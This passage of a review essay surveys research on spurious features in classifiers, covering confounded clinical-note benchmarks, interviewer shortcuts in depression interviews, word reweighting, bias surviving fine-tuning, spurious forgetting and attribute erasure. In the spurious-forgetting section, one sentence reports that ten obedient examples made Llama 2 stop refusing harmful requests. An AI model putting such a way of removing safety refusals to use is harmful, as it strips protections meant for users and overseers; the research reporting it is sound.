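- Hospital notes from the first 48 hours of a stay, where the task was to predict death in hospital. The confounder was whether the patient had come through the emergency room or by another route.
- A hate-speech collection that combined synthetic texts with posts from a white supremacist forum.

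They compared 18 training methods, tried 16 settings for each and repeated the best one five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy after the reversal. The last column is the average for three further datasets, in which the confounders were the patient's sex, the genre of the text and whether a comment mentioned Black people.

| Method | Social history | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average | Average, other datasets |
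|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DeepCORAL | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| GroupDRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

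Upsampling and downsampling were the simplest remedies and the best on average. Of the 15 more complex methods, 14 averaged between 0.56 and 0.60 on the source datasets, barely different from ordinary training. These 14 included a method that masks weights in a trained model, as well as IRM, DeepCORAL and GroupDRO, which Santosh and colleagues had tried on legal documents from different years. The exception, LISA, trains on blends of two texts that share either a label or a source. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that its gains may come from balancing the data as a side effect.

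The scores are still low. Random guessing would get about half the texts in any group right, so ordinary training and both kinds of resampling did worse than guessing on the hospital deaths. All the methods did much better on the social-history sections, probably because these often state drug use outright, whereas early notes contain only indirect evidence of whether a patient will die. This fits Grunenwald and colleagues' finding that classifiers rely more on spurious features when the true signal is weak.

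"Worst-group accuracy" in this benchmark probably means accuracy on the worst source, rather than the usual accuracy on the worst combination of label and source. Changing the number of texts in each combination would not change the accuracy within any of them, except by chance, yet the benchmark's score moves steadily with the strength of the shift. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the texts that follow the training correlation and 40% of those that go against it. If 80% of each source's texts follow the correlation before the reversal and 20% after it, accuracy on each source falls from 80% (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40) to 50% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40), although only the mix of texts has changed.

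This also helps explain why Tan and colleagues could predict the score so well from the size of the shift. A straight line accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in the score on the three source datasets, whereas a model's score on data like its training data predicted its score after the reversal poorly. They suggest that developers fit this line before deployment and then monitor the sources' rates in new data. To monitor those rates, a developer would need true labels for at least a sample of the new texts.

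### No good stopping point

Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues saved each ordinary model ten times during training and looked for a version that did well after the reversal. No version scored nearly as well on the reversed data as on data like its training data, even when they used the reversed test itself to choose the version. Scores on data with the old correlation were high early on, while scores on the reversed data rose slowly or fell. The models had apparently begun to use clues about the source near the start of training.

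### Why resampling works, and what it needs

Resampling changes the training data so that the source no longer predicts the label. In the benchmark, the two common combinations of source and label each made up about 40% of the training texts and the two rare ones about 10% each. Downsampling discards texts from the common combinations until all four are equally large. This leaves about 40% of the texts. Upsampling keeps everything and repeats the rare texts. In general, each text should count in proportion to

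P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

which here is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, for a text from a common combination and 0.25/0.1, or 2.5, for a rare one.

After this change, the classifier could still recognise the source, but that would not help it predict the label. Like balanced greedy sampling, this adjustment works only for a feature the developer has recorded.

Downsampling did as well as upsampling with far fewer texts, although on the source datasets the differences between the two are well within the variation between runs. A large network may easily memorise the texts that upsampling repeats, which would make it less likely to learn features that work for all of the rare combinations.

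Tan and colleagues left the backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because its inventors did not design it for networks that train all their layers. In a side test with default settings, it scored 0.52 on the social-history sections, compared with 0.83 for ordinary training. It did worse than ordinary training on three of five datasets and better on two. In logistic regression, the penalty on weights leads the model to rely on the source feature instead of the words that reveal the source. A BERT model can change its whole representation of the text, so an added source feature may do little to stop it from learning clues to the source. Tan and colleagues still list the adjustment among the methods to try when a classifier proves sensitive to its sources, but that advice seems safer for simple models than for fully trained networks.

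The benchmark covers a narrow set of conditions. Each dataset has two labels and two sources or attributes, and the developer knows the source of every training text. All the models were trained on data with a correlation of the same strength and direction, and the overall shares of labels and sources never changed.

Balancing quickly shrinks the usable sample as the number of sources grows. Forty hospitals and two labels make 80 combinations. If the rarest has five notes, an exactly balanced sample has only 400. Some combinations may be empty, and a continuous confounder such as the severity of an illness has no natural groups to balance. A developer balancing human rights cases by respondent state would face the same shortage, since some states have few cases of one outcome.

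Hiding a note's source may also hide relevant facts, as with respondent states in human rights cases, because a pain clinic and an intensive care unit treat different patients. Tan and colleagues found that texts from different sources stayed separate in their models' internal representations, even with methods meant to bring them together.

### Interviewers who reveal the diagnosis

Sometimes the clue is who is speaking within a document. DAIC-WOZ is a collection of 189 interviews for research on depression and other forms of distress. The interviewer is an animated character called Ellie. A person in another room controls her, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. Many researchers have trained classifiers on both sides of the conversation, reasoning that the questions give context to the answers.

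Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained separate classifiers on the participants' answers and on Ellie's prompts. Graph-based networks reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 with the answers and 0.88 with the prompts, and combining the two gave 0.90. Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, scored 0.72 with the answers and 0.84 with the prompts.

The prompts were informative because Ellie's questions depended on earlier answers. If a participant reported a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions, such as how long ago it was and whether the participant still went to therapy. In one interview shown in the paper, the network relied on four such follow-ups and ignored the question "have you been diagnosed with depression", which Ellie could also ask people who would say no. A Longformer trained on Ellie's side of the second half of each interview,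 where most of these questions occur, scored 0.84, the same as with the full interview. It scored 0.60 with the first half alone.

Whether this feature is spurious depends on the task. A past diagnosis is evidence about a person's present health, and a clinician would take it into account. But this research usually aims to detect depression from how people speak. A classifier that relies on a question about therapy would be of little use for people who have not yet been diagnosed, or with an interviewer who follows a different script.

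*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two more collections. The most striking result came from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 others. A Longformer scored 0.98 with the interviewer's words alone and 0.79 with the participants' words, even though the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible.

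Part of that result could come from how the transcripts were made. Watawana and colleagues used speech-recognition software and attributed everything outside the participants' marked turns to the interviewer. In a printed example from the other new collection, the interviewer's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the software seems to have invented. If it invents phrases during pauses, and depressed people pause differently, the interviewer's text could contain information about the participant's speech. The study doesn't test this.

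The advantage of the prompts was less consistent on new interviews. The DAIC-WOZ scores above come from only 35 development interviews, so one interview can change a score by about three points, and Watawana and colleagues chose each model's best settings on those same interviews. On the 47 test interviews, the graph network scored 0.62 with the prompts and 0.59 with the answers, down from 0.88 and 0.85 in development. The Longformer scored 0.53 with the prompts and 0.68 with the answers. The prompts clearly contain a shortcut, but these small samples don't establish that it usually works better than the participants' own words.

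A developer can remove this clue by deleting the interviewer's side, but an answer such as "yes, I still go to therapy" will reveal the question.

### Note classifiers in later years

The clinical experiments on confounding shift created the shift by sampling. Other researchers have tested classifiers on clinical notes from later years, when sources, patients and writing habits can all change at once.

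*Time Matters* (Liu, He and Huang, 2024) trained models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The study divided the summaries into four three-year periods from 2008 to 2019 and used equal amounts of data from each. For every test period, it compared a model trained on another period with a model trained on that same period, so the difficulty of the test notes could not explain the difference. Whether the other period was earlier or later, the model trained on it did significantly worse in almost every comparison, and usually by more when the periods were further apart.

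Some of the decline may come from the labels. When a summary had only codes from an older diagnosis system, Liu and colleagues converted them to the newer version. If the conversion does not match how doctors and coders use the new codes, a model trained on earlier summaries would have learned slightly different labels.

*Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information in Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* (Güneysu and Benk Ayaz, 2026) avoided outcome leakage by using only what was known before the psychiatrist saw the patient. Its classifiers read the referral note along with the patient's age, sex and referring department, and predicted six kinds of decision, such as whether the psychiatrist would make a decision about medication. The researchers trained the classifiers on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019 and applied them unchanged to 209 patients from 2022 to 2025.

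By the later period, the mix of referring departments and the rates of several decisions had changed substantially. The classifiers were still useful for some decisions but not for others, such as psychosocial treatment, where the AUC was 0.532, barely better than chance. These models used the department as an ordinary predictor, so their later predictions could have reflected each department's old decision rates. We can't tell from the study whether they did, because it includes neither a model trained on the later patients nor one adjusted for the department.

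The same uncertainty affects *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, which tests a system for finding side effects of cancer treatment in medical notes. The system did worse on 884 new notes from May to July 2025 than on older ones, and the researchers attribute this to changes in documentation and the mix of cases. A different mix of cases could alter the rate of side effects in each source's notes, as in the experiments on social-history notes, while different documentation could make the source harder to recognise.

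## Rebalanced data and further training: what they remove and what they leave

Balancing the training data worked fairly well on clinical notes because the developers had one recorded confounder with two values. Most text collections contain thousands of words that are each somewhat more common with one label than with another. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of these words at once.

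They chose tasks in which no single word should settle the answer. SNLI consists of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. Single words still predict the labels. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 of the 2,381 sentence pairs containing "nobody" have the label "contradicts".

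### Balancing thousands of words

Serrano and colleagues gave each training example i a weight qᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1. They wanted every word j and every label y to satisfy

Σᵢ qᵢ · 1[example i contains j and has label y] / Σᵢ qᵢ · 1[example i contains j] = 1/K

where K is the number of labels and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, each label should have an equal share of the weight among the examples that contain any given word. They searched for the weights that minimised the squared deviations from this target, using every word that occurred at least 100 times.

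The table shows the average gap between the labels' shares and what they would be if the word or pair of words were uninformative. The figures for pairs come from 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words in each dataset.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
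| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The method failed on MultiNLI, which already had little imbalance. The average deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.084, so the researchers trained no models on it.

On the other three, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with and without the weights, three times each. For each label, they took the 50 or so words most strongly tied to it and compared the models' accuracy on test examples where such a word appeared with its usual label and on those where it appeared with an unusual one. They used a permutation test to calculate the probability of an advantage at least this large on the usual examples if the errors had fallen at random.

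On SNLI, this probability was at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ without the weights and still at most 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ with them. On QQP, it was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ without them and 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with them. The weighted models showed no significant bias only on QNLI, where the evidence of bias had been weak from the start.

Some of this bias could have come from RoBERTa's pretraining, so Serrano and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, from scratch. These were strongly biased on all three datasets, with or without the weights. On QQP, the evidence of bias was stronger with the weights than without them, although the paper describes it as weakening throughout.

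These probabilities show that some bias remained, but not how much, because even a small gap in accuracy produces a tiny probability on a large test set. The unusual examples may also be inherently harder. People wrote SNLI's sentences about photographs, and a photograph seldom shows anyone's favourite thing, so "favorite" usually comes with the label "neither". Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the unusual examples are poor ones, and an unbiased model might do worse on those too.

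### Why pairs of words became more predictive

A simplified case shows how balancing single words can unbalance pairs. Suppose "nobody" were the only word to balance. The 13 exceptions would have to carry two-thirds of the weight, so each would count about 364 times as much as one of the 2,368 contradictions. (In Tan and colleagues' clinical benchmark, a text from a rare combination of source and label needed only four times the weight of a common one.)

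Suppose "red canoe" occurs in 99 examples, 33 for each label, and one labelled "implies" is also among the 13 exceptions. That example's weight raises the share of "implies" among those 99 examples from 33% to 86%. The method can rebalance "red" and "canoe" separately, using examples that contain only one of them, but it has no target for the pair. The real weights had to balance thousands of words at once, so they were probably less extreme.

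According to the paper's abstract, bias in word pairs worsened in the trained models, but the published measurement is of the weighted data. Serrano and colleagues suggest that models learn the bias of single words along with the predictive pairs, much as the tribunal classifier could replace deleted phrases with overlapping ones. They also point out that weighting adds no variety to the data, so a large network could memorise the exceptions, as with upsampled clinical notes.

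None of these models had first trained on an unweighted version of the task. Their bias comes from an incomplete correction of the data, so we can't use it to judge whether a model keeps relying on a feature it learned in an earlier period.

### Further training on data without the feature

To study that second question, researchers take a model that already relies on a feature and train it on clean data. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows that a linear classifier with many features behaves like the one-phrase classifier. Training moves its weights only in directions that occur in the new data, so its response to a feature absent from that data stays the same.

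Real networks share weights between features, so Salman and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens there. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 on the whole collection. Then they adapted the network to other image tasks in which the square never appeared. Adding the square to test pictures turned more correct predictions into wrong ones than in networks first trained without squares. The effect was strongest when the researchers retrained only the last layer. When they retrained every layer, the effect was weaker, and most other architectures resisted it better than ResNet-18. The number of dog pictures with the square made no consistent difference.

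They found the same with features that occur naturally. One network learned to tell dogs from cats on pictures where people appeared only with dogs. It remained highly sensitive to people after further training on 970 pictures without people. Networks pretrained on the ordinary ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, also kept some of its cues. A yellow circle still skewed their predictions after further training on CIFAR-10, which has no such class, but did not affect networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

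Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, measured how much of a learned shortcut survives further training. They added a small box to some of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, at a position that indicated the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting set, then trained it further on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The table gives accuracy when 60% of the original pictures had a box. For the last column, they replaced the object but kept the box, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the class the box indicated. Guessing would score about 10% there.

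| Further training | No box (%) | Matching box (%) | Randomly placed box (%) | Box kept, object replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

When a picture contained a box, the first two networks' predictions mostly followed it. A developer who tested them only on clean pictures would miss this and see an accuracy of about 76%.

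In a related experiment, a large learning rate did remove the network's reliance on the box. Lubana and colleagues warn that large steps also damage useful features, so the network may need almost as much new data as one trained from scratch. Ash and Adams saw a similar trade-off with warm-started networks.

The networks also stopped relying on the box, even at a small learning rate, if it had predicted the class perfectly in the first round. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to find a new way to classify pictures without boxes. A network that has learned both the shortcut and something useful can do well on clean data with few changes, which leaves the shortcut in place. The second case is probably more common in practice, and it would include a court classifier that had learned some law along with a stock phrase.

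Lubana and colleagues' own method uses both the biased and the clean pictures. It pushes the weights away from the old solution, so that a network halfway between the old and new weights would perform badly, and it trains the network to represent pictures similarly with or without the box. On CIFAR-10, the method nearly eliminated the network's reliance on the cue. It was less reliable on CIFAR-100, where the corrected network still followed the cue 46% of the time when 90% of the original pictures had it.

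### When the feature appears without its old label

Salman and colleagues also tried a target dataset in which the yellow square appeared equally often in every class. The network stopped relying on the square when they retrained all the layers, but still relied on it somewhat when they retrained only the last layer, presumably because the frozen layers mixed the square with features that the last layer needed.

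Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about further training. They trained one network to recognise gender in photographs of faces and three control networks to recognise things like hats. Then they fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 faces to recognise one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. The network that had learned gender was no more biased than the most biased control for seven attributes, but it was more biased for the other four, which included earrings and eyebags.

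With more data, the networks became equally biased, after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. Inherited bias mattered more when the attribute was harder to see than gender and more closely correlated with gender in the new data.

Modest changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. In one dataset, only 20% of the people with eyebags were women, and a network pretrained with the MoCo method had a gap of −0.46 in false positives. Raising the share to 30% reduced the gap to −0.27 without lowering the network's AUC of 0.88. At 40%, the gap was −0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. When the researchers reweighted the existing pictures instead of adding new ones, the gap at 40% was −0.17.

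Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because Salman's group froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the reliance on people in the dog pictures survived even when every layer could change. The contents of the new data seem at least as important. Wang and Russakovsky's pictures showed both men and women with and without each attribute, so training on them could correct a reliance on gender. Training on pictures without people could not correct the reliance on people in the same way.

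The two experiments also differed in what the network inherited. Wang and Russakovsky's source network had learned to recognise gender but not to associate it with eyebags. A network may lose a general sensitivity to gender more easily than a link between a feature and a label that is still in use.

| Experiment | Feature in the new data | Further training | Reliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
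| Yellow square | Absent | Last layer | Clear |
| Yellow square | Absent | All layers | Weaker, but still present in ResNet-18 |
| Yellow square | Equally common in every class | Last layer | Some remained |
| Yellow square | Equally common in every class | All layers | Removed |
| Box, partly predictive | Absent | All layers, small or medium learning rate | Strong |
| Box, partly predictive | Absent | All layers, large learning rate | Removed |
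| Gender | Present with and without the attribute | All layers, 1,024 pictures | Above the controls for 4 of 11 attributes |
| Gender | Present with and without the attribute | All layers, more pictures | Same as a control |

For a court classifier, this suggests that deleting a stock phrase from new judgments is a sensible way to prepare data for a new model but a poor way to correct an existing one. Correcting the existing model requires further training on wins and losses that both contain the phrase.

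### Evidence from text

*UNMASK* recently tested this approach on text. A language model proposed surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code, and the researchers kept those that a trained classifier relied on. They then built a sample with equal numbers of texts for every combination of pattern and label, and retrained only the classifier's last layer on it.

The CivilComments task was to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of religious and other groups were a spurious feature. Retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The correction was far from complete, since BERT's worst-group accuracy was still about 19 points below its average, although some comments in that group may simply be harder to classify.

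The same procedure failed on sentence pairs. It lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without improving its accuracy on pairs where overlapping words point to the wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the frozen layers having spread a syntactic pattern across all three labels, so that a new last layer can't separate it out. Methods that trained the whole network did better. The best raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading pairs, where guessing would score 50%, from 52.4% to 65.0%.

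Pretraining can also limit what a change to the fine-tuning data achieves. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, studied social bias in classifiers that recognise toxic comments or occupations. Simple changes to how often words and labels occurred together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective when the model was pretrained. This differs from Wang and Russakovsky's results on faces, so their figures may not apply to text. Steed and colleagues still consider careful selection of fine-tuning data more promising than correcting the pretrained model, because a correction made before fine-tuning may not improve the final classifier. However, the earlier *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found it effective to reduce a language model's bias on one task and then fine-tune the model on another without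 further correction.

The new data must also contain few examples of the spurious correlation. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained a model on film reviews in which certain actors' names predicted the sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained such a name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name was paired with the opposite sentiment. Even 0.1% had a significant effect. The experiment didn't correct an existing model, but a model that already relies on a name would presumably need no more examples than this to keep doing so.

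### Spurious forgetting

A behaviour that further training suppresses may still be recoverable. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a language model can fail at an old task while still storing the facts that task requires. "Spurious" in the title refers to the forgetting, not to spurious features.

Researchers invented biographies of 200,000 people and trained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those 100,000 people (the old task), and after that about 20,000 new people (the new task). Within 150 training steps on the new task, accuracy on the old one fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

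To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues trained each saved copy of the model for one pass on half of the old questions, then tested it on the other half, which concerned different people. A model that had lost the details of the people in the second half could not have recovered them from the first. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy saved after 150 steps and to 96% for the one saved at the end. They conclude that the model had mostly lost "task alignment", its ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task.

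Recovery can take very little data. After training on ten examples that encouraged total obedience, Llama 2, a chat model, went from refusing all harmful requests in a test to refusing none. Training on ten examples of refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), reports that recovery usually takes 50 to 100 examples and one to three training passes.

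Sometimes a model's old behaviour returns without retraining on any old examples. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* explains how this happened in a model that had learned two sets of facts, each with its own pool of possible answers. The researchers then taught it new facts whose answers all came from the second pool. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and later declined slowly. At first, training moved the model's representations of all the facts in a common direction, towards the new answers. This hid the old facts but hardly changed the differences between their representations. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the common shift shrank and the old facts became accessible again. The slow decline came from separate changes to each fact's representation, which kept accumulating.

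The researchers found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of the old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned details, but not when they were about real products. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful. In both cases, removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts.

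These experiments concern facts, and none of them tests whether a spurious feature can return in the same way. The one-phrase classifier shows that this is possible in principle. Suppose the classifier also has an intercept, which starts at zero, and that in the next period no texts contain the phrase and 97% of claims fail. Training moves the intercept to ln(0.03/0.97), or −3.48, but leaves the phrase's weight at 2.94. Inserting the phrase into a claim now raises the predicted probability of a win from 3% to 37%, so the prediction is still "loss". A tester who counts only flipped predictions would wrongly conclude that the classifier no longer relies on the phrase. If wins and losses later become equally common, further training returns the intercept to zero, and the phrase again produces a 95% probability of a win.

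Comparing probabilities would reveal the reliance in this example, but it could be harder to detect in a neural network. A tester could briefly train the corrected network on a few texts in which the phrase again matches the outcome, and do the same with a network that was never trained on data containing the correlation. If the corrected network learns to rely on the phrase much faster, it has probably retained something from its earlier training.

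## Removing a learned attribute from a trained model

A developer who finds that a trained classifier relies on an attribute, such as a stock phrase or a note's hospital, may want to correct the classifier instead of replacing it. "Removing" the attribute can mean three different things:

- Nobody can recover the attribute from the classifier's internal representation of a text.
- The classifier's predictions don't depend on the attribute.
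- The classifier's accuracy holds when the attribute's correlation with the label changes.

Suppose courts A and B decide the same number of cases, and claimants win 80% of them in A and 20% in B. A perfect classifier that looks only at the merits doesn't use the court, and its accuracy stays at 100% even if the courts' win rates change. But anyone can still guess the court from its predictions alone, because 80% of the wins it predicts are in court A. To hide the court completely, the classifier would have to predict wins at the same rate in both courts, which would make it wrong on at least 30% of cases.

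Predictions can also stop depending on an attribute without becoming robust. If the classifier ignores court A's printed address but still recognises the court's template, deleting the address does not change its predictions, yet its accuracy falls when the courts' outcome rates change. A classifier can also remain accurate while still using an attribute. For example, a phrase that adds 0.1 to a score may never change a prediction if the score without it is always at least 1 or at most −1.

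### What a defeated adversary leaves behind

Gradient reversal, which Santosh and colleagues used on human rights cases, trains an encoder to make a discriminator fail at predicting the attribute. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether the discriminator's failure means the attribute is gone.

They trained small recurrent networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race (estimated from location and wording), gender and age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. They call an attribute "leaked" if any such classifier can beat chance, which was 50% throughout, and "guarded" otherwise.

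| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training (%) | Attacker, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The discriminators ended close to 50%. For sentiment and race, the discriminator scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%, although the two had the same architecture and the same data. On new tweets the attacker reached 59.7%. The gap probably arises because the encoder only has to defeat the current discriminator at each step of training, while the attacker is trained on a fixed encoder.

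Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Training against five discriminators at once lowered the attacker's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task. Elazar and Goldberg also made race correlate with sentiment in the training data, which is closer to the situation of a court artefact. The attacker then reached 60.6% when the network had been trained against a single discriminator, and between 63.8% and 69.4% when the discriminator was larger. The tweets that most consistently leaked their author's race contained rarer words, as the researchers had suspected, because a rare word receives few updates during training. Unusual drafting formulas in judgments might survive for the same reason.

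These figures show that race could be recovered, but not that the sentiment classifier used it. In the balanced data, race would have helped little in predicting sentiment. Still, a developer who wants to claim that an attribute is hidden has to train a new attacker after the encoder is finished, preferably on new texts.

### Better predictions from a more biased representation

Other correction methods target the predictions rather than the representation. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines a family of them in which a weak model first learns the shortcut, and the main model is then trained with less weight on the examples that the shortcut solves. One version multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ =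 2, an example has a weight of 0.01 if p is 0.9 and 0.49 if p is 0.3.

The researchers applied these methods to BERT on MultiNLI, where sentence pairs tend to be labeled "implies" when the second sentence is made up of words from the first. They tested the models on pairs in which this cue is misleading. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the frozen representation, to detect the cue. They measured the probe by compression. A value of 4 means that transmitting the probe's answers takes a quarter of the bits it would take without the representation.

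When the second sentence was an unbroken run of words from the first, ordinary BERT was right on 6.5% of the misleading pairs, and compression was 3.2. The best corrected model was right on 57.6%, and compression was 4.7. The cue misled the corrected model far less often, even though the model represented it more clearly. A model may need to detect the overlap in order to handle overlapping pairs more carefully.

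Mendelson and Belinkov summarise the pattern as a correlation across models between robustness and how easily a probe can extract the bias. The correlation was positive in six of seven comparisons, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757, and negative (−0.257) for negation words on MultiNLI. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, too few for any of these correlations to be significant at the 5% level. Two methods also made models more robust on SNLI while making word overlap harder to extract. Better evidence is that raising γ from 1 to 4 within a single method made the bias steadily more extractable.

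### What linear erasure can prove

An adversary offers no guarantee, but for linear classifiers there is one. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, transforms the representations so that their average is the same for every value of the attribute, while moving them as little as possible. A short argument shows why equal averages are enough. Let h be the representation of a text, z the attribute, and w·h + b the score from any linear classifier. For a convex loss ℓ, Jensen's inequality gives

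E[ℓ(w·h + b, z) | z] ≥ ℓ(w·E[h | z] + b, z)

If E[h | z] is the same vector μ for every z, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives every text the same score, w·μ + b. Therefore, no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

The proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, each 1 or −1, and a phrase is present exactly when they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, the average representation is (0, 0) with or without the phrase, so a linear probe learns nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 when the phrase is present and −1 when it is absent. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers had a hidden layer and could in principle learn such a rule, but Mendelson and Belinkov's linear probes could not. If a developer erases the attribute in a middle layer,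 the nonlinear layers above could also reconstruct it.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution on which the developer computed the averages. Judgments from a later year could have different averages, and a linear classifier could then recover the attribute again.

The proof also does not guarantee stable accuracy, and erasure conflicts with that goal when the source is correlated with the label. Suppose a linear classifier gives wins an average score of 0.7 and losses 0.3 at both courts. Because wins are more common in A, the average score is 0.62 there and 0.38 in B. Erasure makes these two averages equal, so a classifier that still separates wins from losses must, on average, score A's cases lower than B's cases with the same outcome. This violates the robustness condition derived by Tan and colleagues, which requires the output to be independent of the source among texts with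 the same label. A developer could avoid the conflict by computing the erasure on a sample where wins and losses are equally common at each court.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far try to change the representation or the way a network learns it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the representation is often good enough already. Their procedure has four steps:

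1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. From held-out data, draw a small sample with equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and attribute.
3. Run the sample through the frozen network and record the values that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to those values, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. Repeat this on ten balanced samples and average the weights.

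Retraining only the last layer of BERT raised its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, where the attribute was negation words, from 65.9% to 74.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, and average accuracy fell by about five points. GroupDRO, which retrains the entire network and needs the attribute of every training example, reached worst-group accuracies of 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. Retraining a last layer takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images.

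The success of such a small change suggests that the network had learned useful features alongside the spurious ones but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this directly with pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. When 95% of the training backgrounds matched the type of bird, worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. The same network scored 93.7% when the test backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, close to the 94.7% scored by a network trained on balanced backgrounds. A network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on grey.

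These networks had first trained on ImageNet, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they saw the biased data. A second test therefore used networks without pretraining, and images whose easy top half predicted the label and whose bottom half held the true, harder feature. When the top half was right 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could predict the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. It could no longer do so when the top half was always right and the bottom half showed cars and trucks. Court artefacts are seldom perfect predictors, which is encouraging, but the facts that should decide a case are much harder to learn than the difference between a car and a truck.

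In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) conclude that retraining a network's last layer helps but is not fully sufficient. They used photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half the benign cases but none of the malignant ones showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The new layer gave zero weight to 96% of the network's final units. Some of the remaining units responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

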